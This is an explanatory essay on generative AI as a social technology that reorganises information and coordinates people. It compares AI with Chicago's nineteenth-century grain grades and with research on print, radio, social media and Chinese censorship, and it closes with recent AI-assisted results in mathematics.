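# How generative AI reorganises information and coordinates millions of people, and the political and social risks

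## What does it mean that AI reorganises information and coordinates people?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Its best-known form is the large language model ("the model" for short), a statistical model that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt. Most people use a model through a chatbot, a conversational product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An AI agent is a model that can also take actions, such as searching, posting or buying.

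A chatbot reorganises information by drawing on what millions of people have written in books, forums and news sites to answer one person's question. The answer is a few paragraphs long and reads like the work of a single adviser. Because many people use the same model, it can also coordinate them, meaning that their actions fit together or move together, whether or not anyone planned it.

### How a language model works

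Training starts from a mass of text, much of it from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens this gives

$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots P(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$

and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by small step, until the text that people really wrote comes out as probable as the program can make it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) what a prompt does in such a system. It sets a condition, and the answer is a sample from the text that would probably follow those words.

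A model with no further training continues text without being especially helpful, so companies add human judgement. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of people who rate model outputs in the tens of thousands. A second round of training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. (Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It deliberately moves the model away from plain imitation of its training text.)

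Companies train the largest models only at long intervals because training is so expensive, and chatbots use web search to find newer information. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the pages it finds into the prompt. The model's answer then depends on both the huge body of text it was trained on and the handful of pages that the search happened to return.

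Training rewards good performance on average, which can make a model worse on rare questions. Suppose a model is trained on 990 ordinary questions and ten rare ones, and gets all the rare ones right. A change that fixes ten ordinary answers and spoils five rare ones improves the total by five, so training favours it, even though accuracy on the rare questions falls by half. Shalizi describes a related effect inside the model. It can respond sensibly to a prompt nobody has typed before because it treats different-looking contexts as if they were similar, which statisticians call smoothing. Whatever makes two contexts count as similar also determines which differences between them are lost.

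A given model will tend to do best on the subjects its training text covers most, but this argument does not establish how much worse it will do on others. A newer model may well do better on rare questions than an older one did on common ones, and a search can supply a document that the training text lacked. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that a model may give no signal when a question falls outside the subjects its training text covers well.

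### Models as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the sociologist James Evans and Shalizi published their thesis in *Science* in March 2025. They argue that people should see large models as a cultural and social technology through which people use what others have learned, rather than chiefly as intelligent agents in the making. Shalizi describes a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from person to person, as writing and printing did. A social technology is a systematic way of organising relations among people, such as a market, a bureaucracy or an election.

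For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters went into the chatbot's training text, and with the raters who marked its drafts. With access to the model and its training text, researchers can in principle trace an output back to the particular documents that influenced it.

The claim that models are not agents is the most disputed part of the thesis, and critics also question the comparison with older institutions. But one can accept that a model links its users to the many people who wrote its training text without deciding whether it also reasons.

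In a May 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi extend this idea by asking what each social technology leaves out of its picture of the world, and which groups gain or lose from the omission. They expect AI to become entangled with markets and bureaucracies rather than replace them, but they decline to forecast the results.

Much of this comes from older writing on how societies cope with more information than anyone can take in. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and computing, started from the limits of the human mind. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* quotes his 1971 remark that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention". Simon thought that markets and organisations exist partly to sort information that individuals have no time to sort themselves.

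The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), showed how prices reorganise information and coordinate people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it "without an order being issued", most of them never hearing of the mine. Hayek also noticed that official statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, so a central planner loses the local detail that a decision may depend on.

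States nevertheless need such categories. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the anthropologist James Scott used scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony as his model. Officials there reduced woodland to measurements and calculations, and this selective picture let them manage a forest from an office.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom studied how people coordinate without any office directing them. People constantly adjust their actions to one another, as pedestrians do on a crowded pavement, without a coordinator or a common goal. Lindblom called this mutual adjustment, and in a passage quoted by Farrell and Shalizi, he suggested that central coordination "may be only a small part" of all coordination.

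### Chicago's grain grades

Prices and census categories are lossy summaries, meaning they drop detail that nobody can recover from them. Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries "coarse-grainings" and illustrate their politics with the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. They take the story from the historian William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), which tells it in much more detail.

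Until about 1850, grain travelled in sacks. A farmer's wheat was kept separate from everyone else's all the way to New York, and the shipper owned it until the final sale, when a buyer examined a sample and named a price. Then the railways began to bring in wheat by the carload, about 325 bushels at a time, and Chicago's warehouses, known as grain elevators, began using steam power to lift it into tall bins. The machinery worked only with loose grain, and half-empty bins left capital idle, so the operators wanted to mix many farmers' wheat in one bin, but each farmer still owned particular kernels.

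The Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, solved this problem in 1856 by sorting wheat into three categories and setting a quality standard for each. By 1860 there were ten grades. A farmer who delivered a load of No. 2 spring wheat now got a receipt for the same quantity of No. 2 spring wheat, which could come from any farm.

The gains were large. Moving a bushel from railway car to ship cost half a cent in Chicago. In St. Louis, where grain still moved in sacks, the extra handling added six to eight cents per bushel. A dealer in New York could order five thousand bushels by telegraph without seeing them. Merchants could sell grain before it was harvested, and farmers could find a buyer in the middle of winter. Hansen's *Middlemen in the Market for Grain* adds that grading let dealers trade on a larger scale, because they no longer needed strong personal reputations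 with their clients, a requirement that had kept their businesses small.

The grades left out the variation within each one. Under the rules of 1860, spring wheat of more than 59 pounds to the bushel was No. 1, wheat of 56 to 59 pounds was No. 2, and anything lighter was Rejected. A load at 56.1 pounds and a load at 58.9 pounds were both labelled "No. 2", and nobody could tell them apart from the label. But at the boundary between grades, a difference of an ounce might change the price by ten cents a bushel, or $50 on a family's crop of 500 bushels.

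Elevator operators could make money by mixing grades. In Cronon's example, one farmer sells 1,000 bushels at 59 pounds per bushel, which is graded No. 2, and another sells 1,000 bushels at 55 pounds, which is graded Rejected. The operator mixes them to get 2,000 bushels at 57 pounds, all graded No. 2. If the two grades differ in price by ten cents a bushel, the operator earns $100 from mixing.

It is hard to say who lost the $100, because each farmer got the going price for the grade, and in this example both grades were correct. The first farmer's wheat was better than its label, but the market had no price for the difference. The second farmer's wheat sold as No. 2 only because someone else's wheat made up the shortfall in weight. The farmers felt robbed but could not identify a theft. Nor could anyone ban all mixing, because an elevator had to mix at least the grain within each grade.

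When farmers met at Bloomington, Illinois, in April 1870, they denounced monopoly and high charges. They called for new canals and discussed opening the railway tracks to anyone's trains, but did not address the grain grading system. The precise remedies came from people who knew the trade from inside, mainly the Chicago Board of Trade and the city's newspapers. A committee of the Board drafted the article of the state's 1870 constitution that forbade elevators to mix grades without permission, and the next year the legislature put a public commission in charge of inspection. By 1874 eastern ports accepted Chicago's grades without dispute.

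Cronon's evidence supports a more mixed verdict on the system than Farrell and Shalizi's word "rigged". There was fraud, including false weights and counterfeit receipts, but the profit from mixing came from the design of the grades, which also gave farmers a bigger and steadier market than they had ever had.

### From grain to answers

A tenant with a broken boiler might ask a chatbot whether she may withhold her rent. The answer draws on statutes, lawyers' columns and forum posts by other tenants without heating, each with an author, a place and a date. The model pools these documents as the elevator pooled sacks of wheat, and she gets a usable answer in seconds without having to find or judge any source.

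She doesn't see who wrote what, how far the writers disagreed, or the exception in one city's housing code. For most tenants this hardly matters, but a tenant in that city may get the common answer, stated just as confidently. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who has a similar worry about using AI to read citizens' comments to government agencies. The software is good at finding the broad themes but poor at spotting the one comment that contains something new.

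The comparison is weaker on who profits, because generative AI has no direct equivalent of the ten cents a bushel. The nearest counterpart to the person who collected that money is the company that owns the model. Farrell and colleagues warn that concentrated ownership may allow such companies to keep the benefits of efficiency at the expense of others, including the writers whose work the model condenses. They present this as a risk and do not measure it.

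The tenant is worse off than the farmer in one respect. The farmer could weigh wheat and read the rule about 59 pounds, but nobody publishes the internal categories by which a model treats two situations as alike, and researchers can only partly decipher them. Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect citizens to struggle, much as the farmers did, to describe what AI is doing to them. But the tenant is better off in being able to mention the city, ask about exceptions, or open the pages that the chatbot links to, whereas nobody could learn a farm's name from a receipt for No. 2 spring wheat.

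### Three ways of coordinating people

The simplest way a model can coordinate people is to send many of them a shared signal, a message they all receive and act on. For example, if thousands of people in one city ask a chatbot for a quiet beach on a hot Saturday and many get the same recommendation, people who would otherwise have chosen separately go to the same beach and crowd it.

This can happen with any widely available piece of news. Cronon recounts how John Burrows, an Iowa merchant, took 2,500 bushels of potatoes down the Mississippi in the spring of 1844 because he had heard that they fetched $2.00 a bushel in New Orleans. He turned down fifty cents a bushel on the way. But so many other merchants had acted on the same prospect of high prices that the market filled up, and he finally sold to a ship's captain for eight cents a bushel.

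A model can also translate between groups, or match people who have something to offer each other. A mother who reads only Portuguese can use one to settle the details of a school trip with an office that writes only English. Jargon also divides people. Farrell and Shalizi report that the branches of the US armed forces use such different terms that the Defense Department runs a programme to standardise them, and they think models are extremely well suited to translating between them. But they warn that two branches may use different words because they work differently, and a smooth translation can hide that difference until an operation goes wrong.

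Finally, a model can act as a person's agent. If two friends want to have dinner, their agents can compare free evenings, pick Thursday and book a table. This is still what Lindblom calls mutual adjustment, but the software does the adjusting instead of the friends.

Persuasion changes what a person thinks or does, while coordination concerns how the actions of many people relate to one another. Either can happen without the other. The bathers wanted a quiet beach before they asked, so nobody had to change their minds. A chatbot might persuade a thousand users to support a thousand different causes without making their actions fit together any better.

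Coordination also doesn't require a central command that decides on the pattern and gives orders to bring it about. *Coordination in the History of Economics* explains that economists had used the word for things like arranging the routes and trips of a transport system, until Hayek and others extended it in the 1930s to orderly arrangements that no coordinator had made. Chicago's Board of Trade falls between the two, since it wrote the grain grades but left everyone free to decide what to grow, buy and sell. The companies that run chatbots hold a similar position, but they can change their rules more easily, which matters for politics. Changing the grain grades took committees, inspectors and years of public argument, whereas a company can quickly rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany its users' prompts, and people will start to get different advice without having received any order.

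## What did print, radio and social media do to politics?

People have credited or blamed nearly every new medium for the politics that followed it. Such claims are hard to check because media rarely spread at random. Printers, for example, set up shop in busy, literate towns, which might have turned Protestant even without printing. The best studies therefore compare similar places where the medium's reach differed by accident, for example because a hill blocked a radio signal. A few run experiments that randomly assign who sees what.

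Even a study that correctly identifies cause and effect may not show how the medium worked. Suppose 1,000 people want the mayor to resign, but each will go to the main square only if at least 300 others come. None of them knows how the others feel, so the square stays empty. Then all 1,000 read a notice online, and each can see that the others have read it. The notice creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The square fills, but a poll about the mayor taken before and after the notice would find no effect because nobody has changed their mind.

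### Print and the Reformation

*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) tested the old belief that printing helped the Reformation. It estimated that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The estimate relies only on differences in printing that came from a city's distance from Mainz, a technique that economists call an instrumental variable. Johannes Gutenberg developed his press in Mainz around 1450 and printing spread outward from there, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press early, regardless of what their people would later think of Martin Luther.

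The estimate holds only if distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. That is a strong assumption, since cities far from Mainz were often also far from the German-speaking towns where Luther's message first caught on. The size of the effect also depends on which cities are compared. In a 2011 draft, Rubin looked at cities of the Holy Roman Empire within ten miles of a press and estimated an effect of 57.4 points. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than either number.

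The effect of a printing press should depend on what it prints. Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition* (2019), collected data on the output of printers in European cities between 1454 and 1600. Cities whose printers produced more Protestant books were more likely to change their institutions, and cities whose printers produced more business manuals tended to grow. Competition among printers predicted what they printed. One plausible reason is that a magistrate can pressure a single printer more easily than several competing ones.

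Printers may have supplied what local readers already wanted, in which case the books would be a result of religious change and not a cause. *New media, competition and growth* (Dittmar, 2015) addresses this problem by using the deaths of printers. It tracks more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities and finds that a firm's output fell sharply when its owner-manager died early. Such a death changed the competition in a city at a time unrelated to the religious mood there. The links between competition, content and outcomes still held in this test.

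None of this settles whether print changed minds or brought together people who already doubted the Church, and there are no opinion polls from the sixteenth century to consult. A pamphlet could persuade its readers, but if half the town owned it, reformers could also see from it that others shared their views. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall accept that print played a crucial role in Germany, where evangelicals dominated the presses in Luther's first years as a public figure, but they doubt that the same can be assumed elsewhere.

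### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas that could receive radio broadcasts with areas that could not, using geographical differences in reception that were close to random. Control of German radio changed midway through the study period. The Weimar government had broadcast its own political news, but after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the same transmitters carried Nazi propaganda.

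While the republic controlled the news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. The effect reversed during the campaign for the last competitive election, in March 1933. According to a 2013 version of the paper, one month of Nazi control of radio fully undid the harm it had done to the party's vote since 1930. Radio later helped the Nazis enrol new members, and once they were firmly in power, it incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

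Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, and that it had a negative effect where antisemitism had historically been low. In a national average, some of these opposing effects would cancel out.

People vote in private, so a change in votes looks more like persuasion than coordination. Denunciation is harder to classify. A citizen who already hated a Jewish neighbour may have learned from the radio that the police would now listen. In that case, the broadcast changed what the citizen expected others to do, rather than the citizen's view of Jews. The study also compares places rather than individual listeners, and good reception does not prove that anyone tuned in. Police violence against the Nazis' opponents after the takeover may also have been worse in areas with good reception, for reasons unrelated to radio.

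The Rwandan station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott compared RTLM reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for taking part in the violence. Hills blocked the signal to some villages but not to similar ones nearby. Using these differences in reception, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly a tenth of the overall violence.

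Yanagizawa-Drott theorised that coordination mattered alongside the content of the broadcasts. In a 2011 seminar abstract from Harvard's Weatherhead Center, the broadcasts are a "noisy public signal" about the value of violence, from which each listener learns something imperfectly and can guess that others have learned it too. Consistent with this, the broadcasts increased militia violence in villages near those with reception, and these spillovers accounted for more militia violence than the direct effect did. People in the neighbouring villages may have joined because others were joining, but they may also have heard the station's message by word of mouth, in which case the spillover would be indirect persuasion.

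The figure of 51,000 has two further weaknesses. The study uses radio coverage as a proxy for listening, which may be a poor one in a country where many households had no radio or batteries, and it uses prosecutions as a proxy for violence. The study also estimates that about nine-tenths of the violence would have taken place without the station.

### A Russian network and the Chinese censors

The clearest evidence that social media helps people coordinate comes from Russia. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, the country's dominant online social network, contributed to the wave of protests that followed a disputed parliamentary election in late 2011. Cities with many VK users differ from other cities in many ways, so the researchers needed a chance difference in how early cities adopted the network. They used the home cities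 of students who had attended university with VK's founder, because these students could bring the network home early. To avoid just picking out cities with ties to a good university, they controlled for the home cities of students who had attended several years earlier or later.

Cities with more VK users for this reason had more protest. Support for the government also rose in those cities, though it should have fallen if the network had worked by spreading criticism of the government. The researchers found no sign of increased polarisation. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. People can read a critical article on either network, but they need to be on the same network as their friends to see which of them plan to protest. The effect appeared only above a certain level of use, as one would expect if a network is of little use for organising until enough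 people have joined.

Like many studies of its type, this one has a narrow base, relying on the home towns of a few cohorts at a single university and covering one wave of protest in one country. Its measure of support for the government depends on what Russians were willing to report, and some may have been cautious. But caution alone would not explain why support was higher where VK was more common, or why splitting users between two networks reduced protest.

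A government that understood this would worry more about crowds than about complaints, and China's censors behaved this way in the early 2010s. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. The researchers picked out 87 bursts, short periods when the number of posts on a topic jumped, and identified the event behind each one.

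For protests and other events that might bring people together outside the government's control, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than in quieter times. For government policies and other news, the share was one and four points lower, respectively. Censors removed about 80% of posts about the first kind of event, and posts that supported the state fared no better than posts that attacked it.

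Individual cases make the pattern vivid. Censors left up a post that accused the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi, of greed and contempt for life and claimed that all its officials had mistresses. They took down a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's efforts to protect people whose homes it was demolishing, because the bombing was the sort of event that might set off protests. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation sent shoppers in Zhejiang province rushing to buy it. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, and censors removed it in large numbers. King and colleagues conclude that the Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains". (The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which the censors removed all the time.)

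This study missed posts that software had held back before they reached the web, so the same researchers ran an experiment. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites and randomly assigned posts they had written to the accounts. To learn how the censorship software worked, they also set up their own Chinese social media site, closed to the public, and the software company's staff advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Automatic screening affected large numbers of posts on two-thirds of the sites. But as in the earlier study, criticism appeared, even of top leaders, while censors removed posts about real-world events that could lead to collective action.

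Other scholars think the theory is too neat. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a later article on what drives Chinese censorship, cites research by Tai, who concluded in 2014 that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy, whether or not a crowd is likely to gather. King and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not capture arrests, threats or posts that people were too frightened to write. Censors' behaviour is also evidence of what officials feared, not necessarily of what would have brought people onto the streets. Still, the theory fits the Russian evidence, and it implies that a country can permit a great deal of open complaint while its citizens remain unable to organise.

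### Mobile internet and trust in government

Mobile internet seems to have changed many people's opinions of their governments. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of the spread of 3G mobile networks with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as a region gained mobile internet.

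Mobile internet reduced approval of the government only where the government did not censor the internet. The fall was larger where the government censored newspapers and broadcasters, because people had more to learn from their phones. Guriev and colleagues found that approval rose in the few countries with the least corruption. Mobile internet also brought people's views closer to the facts. After events such as the 2016 leak of the Panama Papers, which exposed offshore accounts, people in regions with 3G became more likely to perceive corruption.

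This looks like persuasion through true information, but the voting results don't fully fit that explanation. As 3G spread in Europe, parties in government lost votes and populist anti-establishment parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had merely learned that their rulers were corrupt, any opposition party should have benefited. Perhaps voters lost faith in established parties in general, or perhaps populists used the new medium better. The study's main weakness is that phone companies decide where to build. If they built first in regions where politics was already changing, some of the measured effect comes from that change rather than from 3G.

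These results seem to conflict with those from Russia, where wider use of VK was associated with more support for the government. It is unclear why. The two studies measure different things, since 3G gives people access to news sites as well as friends, and an average over 116 countries may not hold in any particular one. The exception that Guriev and colleagues found for the world's least corrupt countries does not explain the difference, because Russia was not among them.

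### Experiments on Facebook users

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on all adult American users who logged in (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 people saw the same message without the pictures of friends, and 613,000 saw no message.

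The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. People who got the message with the faces of friends who had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who got no message. The message without the faces had no measurable effect.

The message also affected the friends of people who received it. For each close friend who had received the message with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, while more distant Facebook friends made no detectable difference. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 directly and 280,000 through close friends. The estimate for close friends is less certain because it multiplies a tiny effect per friend across a huge network, and the researchers chose the cut-off for a "close" friend arbitrarily. The direct effect is also uncertain, with a margin of error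 running from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. But Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, even though voters in such elections already hear from many campaigns.

The message named no candidate and made no argument about policy. It got people to vote, which most already approved of doing, by showing them that others were voting. This is closer to coordination than to persuasion. In total, it raised turnout by 0.14% of the voting-age population. That is a small share, but Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Facebook showed its message to almost everyone. A company that showed it only to one party's likely supporters might tip a close race without persuading anybody,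 though the experiment did not test this.

Ten years later, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested what happens when people leave the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day there. They randomly chose 27% of them to be paid $150 for staying away for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to do so for one week. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

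Leaving Facebook lowered people's scores on knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. That is less than a fifth of the 0.54 gap between college graduates and other people in the study. Leaving also made people less likely to believe three false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but the change in the overall score for spotting falsehoods was not statistically significant. Earlier evidence on false beliefs is also weak. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) cites a 2016 survey that found no clear relation between Facebook use and political misperceptions among American adults.

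Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Dislike of the other party barely changed. Among people who left Facebook, it fell by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. A fall of that size would equal about a year and a half of the long-term rise in such dislike in the United States.

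Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump by an amount equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. The result fell just short of the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance, so it may be due to chance. A real effect of this size would be large enough to matter in a close election.

Turnout did not change detectably either, which is consistent with the 2010 experiment. Allcott and colleagues could only rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points, and the "I Voted" message changed turnout by a quarter of that. Bond and colleagues could detect such a small effect because they had the voting records of 6.3 million users, far more people than took part in the 2020 experiment.

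Studies have produced different results on whether leaving Facebook reduces polarisation. In an earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, people who left Facebook moved 0.10 standard deviations closer together on political issues. In the 2020 experiment, the effect was close to zero. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people get political content from so many sources during a presidential campaign that leaving one hardly matters, or that the choice of issues explains the difference. A companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), supports the 2020 result. Researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

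### One user or a whole city

The 2020 experiments do not show that social media has little political effect. The participants were unusual, since Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and only 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to leave for the money on offer. Five or six weeks is also short compared with the years over which people form political habits.

The bigger problem is that these experiments removed individuals from a network that everyone else was still using. Newspapers still covered what happened on Facebook, and friends still talked about it. Allcott and colleagues warn that closing a platform could have different effects from taking a few people off it. The Russian and Rwandan studies compared whole cities and villages, so they could detect effects that spread from person to person. That may be one reason they found larger effects, along with the differences between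 an American election and a genocide.

Coordination is the kind of effect that an experiment on individuals is most likely to miss. In the example of the 1,000 people who want their mayor to resign, suppose a researcher pays ten of them to leave the network. The other 990 still read the notice and fill the square, and some of the ten hear about it from a neighbour and join them. The researcher would find that the network makes hardly any difference to who protests, even though nobody would come to the square if the mayor shut the network down.

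## Does the comparison with earlier technologies hold?

The history of print, radio and social media is a guide to AI only if models resemble those technologies in the respects that mattered. The argument from history has three steps:

1. Models condense what people have written and pass it on to others.
2. Earlier technologies that condensed or spread information changed politics, for example by giving power to whoever controlled them and by helping people act together.
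3. Models will therefore raise similar problems.

Generative models do reorganise information, but they now also produce results that no person has written down. There is historical evidence for the comparison, but it is uneven. German radio held the Nazis back under one government and helped them under the next, so radio had no single effect for AI to repeat. People also tend to remember the technologies that transformed society and forget the rest. Farrell and colleagues, who make the argument from history, allow that a new cultural technology may have limited effects, and give Wikipedia as an example.

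The weakest part of the comparison is the inference that generative AI will affect society as earlier technologies did because it also condenses information. Grain grades made money for the owners of grain elevators, but encyclopedias also condense information and have no such effect. To predict a similar effect from generative AI, one has to show that it shares the feature that caused the effect.

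### How to check an analogy

*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) offers a method for assessing comparisons between AI and earlier technologies. The three Google researchers complain that people who call AI the new printing press rarely explain which property of printing they mean. They might mean that AI spreads text widely, that it weakens established authorities, or that culture will change quickly, and each would call for a different policy.

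Their method is to specify the human activity that a technology affects, the principle by which it organises that activity, and the machinery that puts the principle into practice. The telegraph shows why the activity matters. It shortened the time between an event and the news story about it, and in commodity markets it gave rise to modern financial speculation.

Qadri and colleagues also distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the technology itself, from those that depend on people's choices. A printing press always produces identical copies, but it split the Catholic Church only because reformers translated religious texts into everyday languages and local princes protected the reformers.

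People use generative AI to look things up, as they use a book's index, a library catalogue or a search engine. Those tools point to a document that has an author and an address, whereas a model composes an answer from patterns across its whole training text, so it belongs to a different tradition. It also differs from an encyclopedia, whose editors decide what matters and are accountable for their decisions. A model's answers mostly reflect whatever is common in its training text, and its users can't see which views were in the minority.

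Qadri and colleagues conclude that losing track of sources is a structural consequence of using models that links and citations cannot undo. They think web search helps only partly, because the model still rewrites the passages it finds. This seems too strong. A tenant who opens the linked page about her city's housing code has found the source, however the chatbot paraphrased it. Companies could also let researchers trace more answers back to the training text. Qadri and colleagues present no data on how often people check sources, and they concede that the line between structural effects and choices is open to dispute. The distinction is still useful for judging what is new about chatbots.

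### Four differences from older technologies

Every reader of a pamphlet reads the same words, while a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. The notice about the mayor filled the square by creating common knowledge, since its readers knew that the others had read it. If 1,000 people privately ask a chatbot whether the mayor should go, they may all get the same answer without knowing that the others did, so the square stays empty. Models are therefore probably worse than print or radio at this kind of coordination, unless people compare their answers. But answers in different words can still give the same advice, just as a tax office's letters to individual taxpayers all follow the same rules.

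A second difference is that a few companies run the main AI systems, whereas sixteenth-century Europe had thousands of printing firms and nobody owns market prices. Radio is a better comparison in this respect, because the German government controlled the transmitters and could reverse their political message in a few weeks. This difference may also fade. Farrell and Shalizi expect a less centralised economy if small, cheap models come to do much of the work of large ones.

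A company can also change its model for every user at once. Radio stations could change just as fast, but their listeners all heard the change and could discuss it. A chatbot's users see only their own answers, which vary even when the model stays the same. If a company altered its model so that 55% of its answers on a new tax were favourable instead of 50%, an outsider would need about 1,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Farrell and Shalizi argue that companies would struggle to tilt a model precisely, because even its developers understand little of how it works inside. That limits the risk somewhat, but a crude tilt could still matter in a close election.

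Finally, unlike books or prices, models increasingly act as agents. The nearest older equivalent is a bureaucracy, which acts through officials. The computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argued in 2019 that an official who meets a strange case uses it to understand the policy better, while an algorithm applies the categories it already has, sometimes with misplaced confidence. They were writing about older software, and a current model may recognise an odd case and ask for help. But officials can also refuse an order, and replacing them with software could reduce the public's influence over government. The argument from history has the most trouble with this difference, because its best-known version denied that models were agents.

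### Are models agents?

In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are not intelligent agents and that giving the same designs more data and computing power ("scaling") would not change this. In their view, models had "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply generated text and images, whereas intelligent agents perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and think up new goals. They accepted that a machine might do this one day, but judged every existing attempt very far from human abilities.

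On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$, or about a million when *x* is a trillion. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge instead published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof.

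The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis itself and not an easier statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have themselves been mathematically proved never to approve a faulty argument, provided standard set theory is sound.

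*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on how much of the work was Claude's. By his account, he planned to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right version of that plan, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone.

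That objection is weaker against the collection of results that OpenAI introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), which came from an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

The collection grew in November to include a result about matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. Multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about $n^3$ steps by the ordinary method. An earlier result had shown that about $n^{9/4}$ steps are enough, which for *n* = 10,000 means roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The new paper gives a proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that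 if the proof holds, the long-standing conjecture that the number of steps could come close to $n^2$ is false.

OpenAI chose which results to publish. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 research questions and the published collection contains 375 series of results. Most questions seem to have produced nothing that OpenAI chose to release.

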